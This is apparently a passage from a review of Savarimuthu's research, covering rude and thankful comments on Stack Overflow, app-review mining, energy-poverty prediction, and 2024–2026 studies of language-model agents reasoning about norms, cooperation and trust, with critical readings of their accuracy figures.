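### Rudeness and thanks on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and its moderators delete comments that break the rules. Deletion is a sanction that leaves a trace, which makes the site useful for studying norms. In *Norm violation in online communities*, Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2020) studied two sets of Stack Overflow comments.

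The first set consisted of 56,382 comments that an automatic detector had flagged as potentially offensive between May 2016 and January 2020. Many were already gone, so the researchers relied on the word or phrase that the detector had matched, which was available for 19,872 comments. Personal harassment and swearing made up 33% each, other unwelcoming language 31.5% and racial abuse 2%. Moderators had deleted 28% of the comments, and commenters had withdrawn another 9% after a moderator contacted them. Another 45% had disappeared for unknown reasons, and 18% were still on the site. The percentages cover only language on the detector's word list, so they would not include rudeness expressed in polite words.

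For the second set, the researchers saved the comments posted under Java and Python questions on 2 December 2019 and checked which ones later disappeared. By mid-February, 3,221 had gone. Only nine were harassment. Thanks made up 12%, and apologies and welcomes 2% each; Stack Overflow regards such pleasantries as clutter. The remaining 84% went into a category called "no longer needed", and the specific reason they disappeared is unknown.

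The rule against saying thank you shows why newcomers need to identify norms, since thanking people is usually polite. Cheriyan and colleagues proposed a system that would check a comment before its author posts it, explain which norm it breaks and suggest a politer wording. If the author posted it anyway, the system would alert a moderator. In 2020 they had not yet built the system.

Savarimuthu continued this work in two papers on offensive language. The first, written with Cheriyan and Cranefield in 2021, covers how to detect and reduce it in four software engineering communities. The second, from 2023, examines it as a barrier to social inclusion in projects on Gitter, a chat service for developers.

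Also in 2023, he, Cranefield and three co-authors published a paper at IJCAI, a major artificial intelligence conference, on how communities disagree about what counts as a violation and change their minds over time. Their method, Cross-community Adapter Learning, uses adapters, which are small add-ons to a trained language model. Developers can train an adapter for a new task without changing the rest of the model, which takes much less computing than retraining the whole model.

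The Stack Overflow detector relied on an earlier approach, combining word patterns with statistical classifiers such as naive Bayes, which uses the words in a comment to estimate how likely it is to be offensive. Large language models can take much more of the context into account, and Savarimuthu has since tried them on norm violations among agents.

### App reviews and useless data

Reviews of mobile apps contain bug reports and requests for new features, but popular apps get far more reviews than their developers can read. Savarimuthu worked on this problem with Sherlock Licorish, also of Otago, and several students. Their papers from 2016 to 2022 cover ways to group reviews by topic and rank the requests in them, so that developers know what to fix first.

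In *Appsent*, Malgaonkar, Lee and colleagues (2019) turned some of this into a prototype that extracts users' opinions of particular features and displays them visually. People who tried it found it easy to use and its analysis helpful. Their responses are evidence about the interface and don't show that the tool helps developers make better choices about what to fix.

With Jacqueline Corbett of Université Laval in Canada, Savarimuthu studied reviews that contain no useful information, which they call data waste. In papers published between 2020 and 2023, they first measured how much data waste app reviews contain, then used machine learning to detect and reduce it. They present this as a matter of sustainability, presumably because storing and processing worthless text takes energy. The University of Otago describes the aim as preventing people from generating useless data, which would save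 more than deleting it later.

### Crime maps and energy poverty

Two other projects apply AI to social problems. In 2014 Savarimuthu, Maryam Purvis and a co-author published a method for extracting information about crimes from online newspaper articles so that it can be mapped. In *Tackling Energy Poverty with Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper in a conference track for emerging research, Savarimuthu and Corbett (2024) tried to identify households that can't get or afford the energy they need for things like heating, cooking and washing. Their machine learning models predicted energy poverty with high accuracy from patterns of consumption, but the data were simulated for New Zealand conditions. A model can do well on such data by learning the assumptions built into the simulation, and consumption in real households may be less regular.

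## Norms, trust and cooperation in language-model agents, 2024–2026

The fullest published statement of Savarimuthu's views on norm-aware AI is a 2024 position paper, *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*. In it, Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield argue that researchers should build normative agents around large language models (LLMs) instead of relying on hand-written logic. The paper has no experiments. Savarimuthu co-wrote, but did not lead, five other papers from 2024 to 2026 that report experiments.

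### The trouble with hand-written norms

In a traditional normative system, a programmer translates each norm into formal logic and often gives it to the agents in advance. Savarimuthu and colleagues call reasoning with such norms brittle and limited to particular environments. In an open society, norms change after the programmer has finished, and many are too nuanced to capture in logic. An LLM has learned a lot about human behaviour from its training text, so an agent could ask it in ordinary language which norms apply, what the penalty is for breaking them and what to do instead.

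They plan to add three abilities to a common design for LLM agents, which has one module each for profile, memory, planning and actions.

Norm discovery means learning which norms a society has. The simplest way is to ask a general-purpose LLM. For a particular culture or workplace, developers could fine-tune the LLM on examples that people have labelled. But a fine-tuned model covers only the norms in its training data, so the planning module would also detect sanctions, such as someone being told off, and infer the norm behind them. The memory module would store each new norm to avoid retraining the LLM. This is close to Savarimuthu's 2010 method, except that a programmer would no longer need to specify what a sanction looks like.

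Norm reasoning means working out which norm applies now and whether anyone has broken it. An agent could describe the situation to an LLM and ask which norm applies, name a norm and ask whether it applies, or ask a series of narrower questions. It could handle familiar norms quickly from memory and consult the LLM only about unfamiliar ones.

For norm conformance, the action module would prompt the LLM to choose among acceptable actions, and the agent would then carry out the chosen action.

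### Rosie and the scissors

The position paper's main example is Rosie, a robot that looks after a child under three at home. The child wants to cut up paper and colour the pieces, and asks for large scissors.

1. Rosie knows some general norms but not how they apply to every request. It asks an LLM trained on childcare scenarios whether fetching the scissors would break any.
2. The LLM answers that it would break two.
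3. Rosie asks for an alternative that breaks neither norm and still lets the child cut paper. The LLM suggests safety scissors, if the child's mother agrees.
4. Rosie tells the child this. Its planning module then has to turn the words into actions: ask the mother, fetch the safety scissors and hand them over.
5. Rosie stores what it has learned about scissors, so it needn't ask the LLM next time.

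Rosie is the kind of socially aware software that Savarimuthu spoke about in his inaugural lecture later that year, but it is a thought experiment. The example also assumes that the LLM gets the answer right. If the LLM missed a norm in step 2, Rosie could store the mistake in step 5 and repeat it without checking again.

### Who proposes new norms?

Savarimuthu and colleagues also suggest using an LLM as a governor to oversee a whole agent society. It would observe all interactions and judge whether a norm was emerging, established or declining. It could also detect conflicts between norms, suggest ways to resolve them and propose more efficient norms. The LLM would hold a lot of centralized power, much like the normative adviser in Savarimuthu's first norm simulations.

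In a model of norm entrepreneurship from the same year, ordinary agents propose the norms. Anavankot, Cranefield and Savarimuthu (2024), in *NEMAS*, simulated two agents whose paths are about to conflict as they cross a park, represented as a grid. One of them, the norm entrepreneur, works out plans that would let both get through. It calculates each agent's "regret", which is how much worse a plan is for that agent than its best route. If one plan has the lowest total regret and splits it equally, the entrepreneur proposes that plan. Otherwise it offers two sets of plans, one better for each agent. Each agent picks its favourite, and then they toss a virtual coin. In one of the four park layouts, this narrowed 100 possible plans to two proposals. A plan is meant to become a norm when agents reuse it and enough others accept it, but the experiments didn't test this because they involved only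 two agents. Amritha Menon Anavankot, a PhD student whom Savarimuthu co-supervises, wrote the code and the article. The model doesn't use an LLM, though the position paper recommends trying norm entrepreneurship with LLM agents.

### Five challenges and a forecast

Savarimuthu and colleagues list five obstacles:

1. Agent architecture: an LLM produces text, so developers need a way to turn its text into actions, and to turn what an agent perceives and believes into prompts.
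2. Model limits: LLMs hallucinate (they make things up), reason less well than people and need carefully written prompts.
3. Computing cost: most researchers can't afford to train an LLM, and even fine-tuning one or paying to use a commercial one can be expensive.
4. Data: fine-tuning for a particular job or culture takes labelled examples, which are costly to collect, and LLMs do much worse in languages with little training text.
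5. Ethics: there are open problems with privacy, transparency, reproducibility, explainability and bias, and some researchers object to using AI for moral reasoning.

They expected most of the LLM-related problems to be largely resolved "in the near future". They pointed to retrieval-augmented generation, which reduces hallucination by looking up relevant documents and adding them to the prompt, and to low-rank adaptation, which reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning. They invited multi-agent researchers to work on the first challenge.

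### Can an LLM tell when someone breaks a norm?

Shawn He of Massey University led a pilot study published alongside the position paper. In *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (2024), He, Ranathunga and colleagues generated 80 stories about a family of four. Each story is a log of 6 to 30 events, such as "Peter entered the study", including irrelevant ones such as a cat meowing. For every story, three LLMs judged whether anyone had broken each of ten household norms. Three people also judged each story, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

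| Accuracy | ChatGPT-4 | Mixtral | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten norms | 86% | 81% | 58% |
| Five prohibitions | 90.25% | 87.25% | 68.5% |
| Five obligations | 82.5% | 73.75% | 47.75% |
| Keep fruit and vegetables (except bananas) in the fridge | 62.5% | 28.75% | 21.25% |

These figures are less impressive than they look. ChatGPT-4 missed 51% of the violations that people had identified, and wrongly reported a violation in 4% of the other cases. Together with its overall accuracy, these rates imply that only about a fifth of the cases were violations. A program that always answered "no violation" would therefore have scored nearly 80%, about as well as Mixtral and much better than Llama 2. (The comparison is slightly unfair to ChatGPT-4, which often answered "cannot be determined". The researchers counted that as a "no".)

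The gap between prohibitions and obligations is also less certain than it looks, because with only five norms of each type, a couple of hard ones can produce it. Besides the fridge norm, the LLMs struggled with the obligation that whoever is closest to a ringing phone should answer it, which is difficult to judge without a floor plan. Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that prohibitions may be more common in the training data.

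By 2026 the group was testing multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Oishik Chowdhury, one of Savarimuthu's students, was lead author of *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026), which used five familiar norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. GPT-4o wrote six short stories for each norm, in which, for example, someone follows the norm and gets praised, or breaks it and gets scolded. It also turned the 30 stories into four-panel comic strips. The models answered eight questions about each version, including what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

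| Accuracy | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (free to use) | 97.5% | 85.41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 76.66% |
| Average of all five models | 95.33% | 83.58% |

The other two models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and InternVL3. Two of the authors supplied the correct answers, and two outsiders who each checked one of the five norms agreed with those answers at least 95% of the time. GPT-4o might have had an advantage with pictures it had drawn itself, so the group redrew the littering stories with another image generator. GPT-4o still came first. The group did not run a similar check for the text stories, which GPT-4o had also written.

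The hardest stories involved a metanorm, which is a norm about how to respond when someone breaks a norm. A bystander scolds both the person who broke the norm and others who failed to object. Median accuracy on these stories was 75%, compared with 95.8% for stories about ordinary violations and 90.6% for stories in which people followed the norm. Many models wrongly answered the key question of whether anyone punished people for not punishing. The answer is "yes" in only five of the 30 stories, so a model could score well on that question by always answering "no". As in the 2024 pilot, high average accuracy can hide failures on rare cases that are the most important to get right.

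### Punishment in a restaurant

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) examined whether LLM agents that can punish each other behave as predicted by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 mathematical model, in which punishment can sustain cooperation. Its joint first authors were Kavindu Warnakulasuriya, Prabhash Dissanayake and Navindu De Silva of the University of Moratuwa in Sri Lanka.

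The agents face the diner's dilemma. Four of them agree to split a restaurant bill, and each can order a budget meal or a nicer, more expensive one. Ordering the expensive meal is tempting because the others pay for most of it, but everyone is worse off if they all do it. Each agent has one of four strategies, written into its prompt:

- An easy-going cooperator orders the budget meal and never punishes.
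- A cooperator-punisher orders the budget meal and punishes those who don't.
- A moralist does the same, but also punishes agents who fail to punish.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, then switches to the budget meal for good.

Punishing costs the punisher *k* points and the punished agent *p* points. After each meal, an agent compares its score with that of a randomly chosen agent and may copy its strategy:

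chance that A copies B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(A's score − B's score))

A copies B half the time if their scores are equal, 88% of the time if B is two points ahead, and 12% of the time if B is two points behind.

The group ran six simulations of ten rounds, each with eight agents powered by Llama 3 70B.

| Penalty | Start with 2 reluctant cooperators | Start with 3 reluctant cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the LLM | Reluctant cooperators took over by round 2 | Reluctant cooperators took over |
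| *p* = 3, *k* = 1 | Moralists and cooperator-punishers coexisted | All became moralists |
| *p* = 6, *k* = 1 | All became moralists | Moralists and cooperator-punishers coexisted |

Punishment worked only when the researchers set the penalties. The LLM's own penalties were apparently too mild to make ordering the expensive meal a losing strategy. The differences between the *p* = 3 and *p* = 6 runs probably don't mean much, because each setting was run only once. Moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same once nobody is left to punish, so agents following the formula switch between the two at random.

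Warnakulasuriya and colleagues conclude that LLM agents can replicate the mathematical model's predictions, which is true in a fairly limited sense. The agents followed their assigned strategies with 100% accuracy when they ordered, but a formula determined when they switched strategies. The experiment therefore shows that an LLM can reliably carry out a written strategy, but it provides little evidence about whether LLM agents would come to cooperate on their own.

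*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), from outside Savarimuthu's group, tested agents that wrote their own strategies. The best-performing half passed theirs on to the next generation. Cooperation evolved reliably among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, but not among Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents. The effect of costly punishment also differed between models. A result from Llama 3 alone may therefore not hold for other LLMs.

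### Reasoning about trust

Anushka Debnath, another student Savarimuthu co-supervises, led two further papers, both on trust, with Emiliano Lorini of Toulouse University as a co-author. Both papers draw on Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's theory that trusting someone means believing they are able and willing to do something that serves your goal.

For the pilot study in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) wrote five conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student. The student starts well, misses two deadlines without asking for help, then leaves for a job in industry. After each conversation, four LLMs described both people's goals, assessed the trust between them and suggested how to improve it. In a second task, the LLMs played either a supervisor or a student and planned how to win the other's trust.

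GPT-4o did best overall, and Gemma 2 9B did worst. After the missed deadlines, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemma all correctly identified trust as low, while Mixtral mostly did not. However, Debnath scored the answers from 0 to 3 by comparing them with her own, so the scores measure agreement with one person. The role-play task provides even weaker evidence because nobody on the other side responded to the plans. The advice, such as replying warmly and arranging a meeting, is sensible, but the study can't show that it builds trust.

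The later study looked inside a model instead of at its answers. Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, asked which of five theories of trust best matches how GPT-J-6B, a small open model, represents the concept. They proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-4o wrote 100 one-line stories in which an office worker, Katherine, trusts her colleague Alice, and 100 in which she does the opposite.
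2. The researchers ran the stories through GPT-J and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.
3. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a vector, or direction, that stands for trust.
4. They did the same for related concepts, such as competence and honesty, and measured how closely each one's direction matched that of trust. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

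A concept counted as strongly related if it scored above 0.6. In a separate comparison of 60 emotions and attitudes, about 20% of pairs scored above that threshold.

| Theory | Average score | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | 0.730 | 8 of 10 |
| Marsh | 0.697 | 7 of 9 |
| McAllister | 0.670 | 4 of 5 |
| McKnight | 0.664 | 5 of 6 |
| Mayer | 0.453 | 5 of 9 |

Debnath and colleagues conclude that Castelfranchi's theory fits best, partly because it has the most concepts above the threshold, but it also has the most concepts overall. By share of concepts above the threshold, McKnight's theory does slightly better, and the top four are nearly tied. Mayer's low average is largely due to one concept, risk, which scored −0.85. Without it, the average would be about 0.62.

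The risk score is strange because the stories behind it show Katherine taking a risk to help Alice, which isn't really the opposite of trusting her. The group attributes the score to GPT-J not linking risk to trust as Mayer's theory does. The method may instead have picked up something about how GPT-4o worded the stories.

Benevolence also scored slightly below zero. This fits with *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), which compared how LLMs and people express trust through decisions such as how much money to lend someone. Competence and integrity mostly affected LLMs' decisions in the same direction as people's, but the match was weakest for benevolence. The 2026 study covered only GPT-J, which is far smaller and older than current LLMs, so it is not good evidence about LLMs in general.

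### Did the problems ease?

The 2024 forecast seems to have been partly right about model limits. ChatGPT-4 scored 86% in 2024 and GPT-4o scored 98.75% in 2026, but the second test was easier in important ways. It used stories of about 100 words, each about one well-known norm, whereas the first test had long event logs and ten norms to check, some of them unusual.

Prompting and hallucination were still problems in 2025. In the 2024 pilot, He and colleagues had to tell the models who was married to whom, that nobody else was in the house and that events not in the story hadn't happened. A year later, Warnakulasuriya and colleagues found that long, complex prompts led to inconsistent answers and made-up reasoning. In the trust pilot, GPT-4o credited the professor with advice he hadn't given. The error was minor, but it led the group to recommend treating LLMs as sources of advice, not truth.

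The newest LLMs in the experiments date from early 2025. Much stronger ones have appeared since, so the experiments don't show how well the best current models would do, and the difficulty with metanorms in particular may be out of date. None of the five studies tested retrieval-augmented generation or low-rank adaptation, the two remedies named in the position paper.

Running time and request limits still constrained the group's work in 2025. With only eight agents, the restaurant simulation took about 15 minutes per round and 2.5 hours for a full run, on a free service that capped the number of requests. Data was less of an obstacle for common norms, since the models in the 2026 study did well without fine-tuning. The models have not been tested on norms specific to one culture.

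Agent architecture has progressed somewhat. The restaurant agents turned an LLM's output into actions in a simulated world, but they only had to choose a meal and decide whom to punish. Rosie would need to handle almost any request a child might make. The experiments barely address the ethical problems, and Savarimuthu has made no known public statements on AI risk, accountability or regulation.
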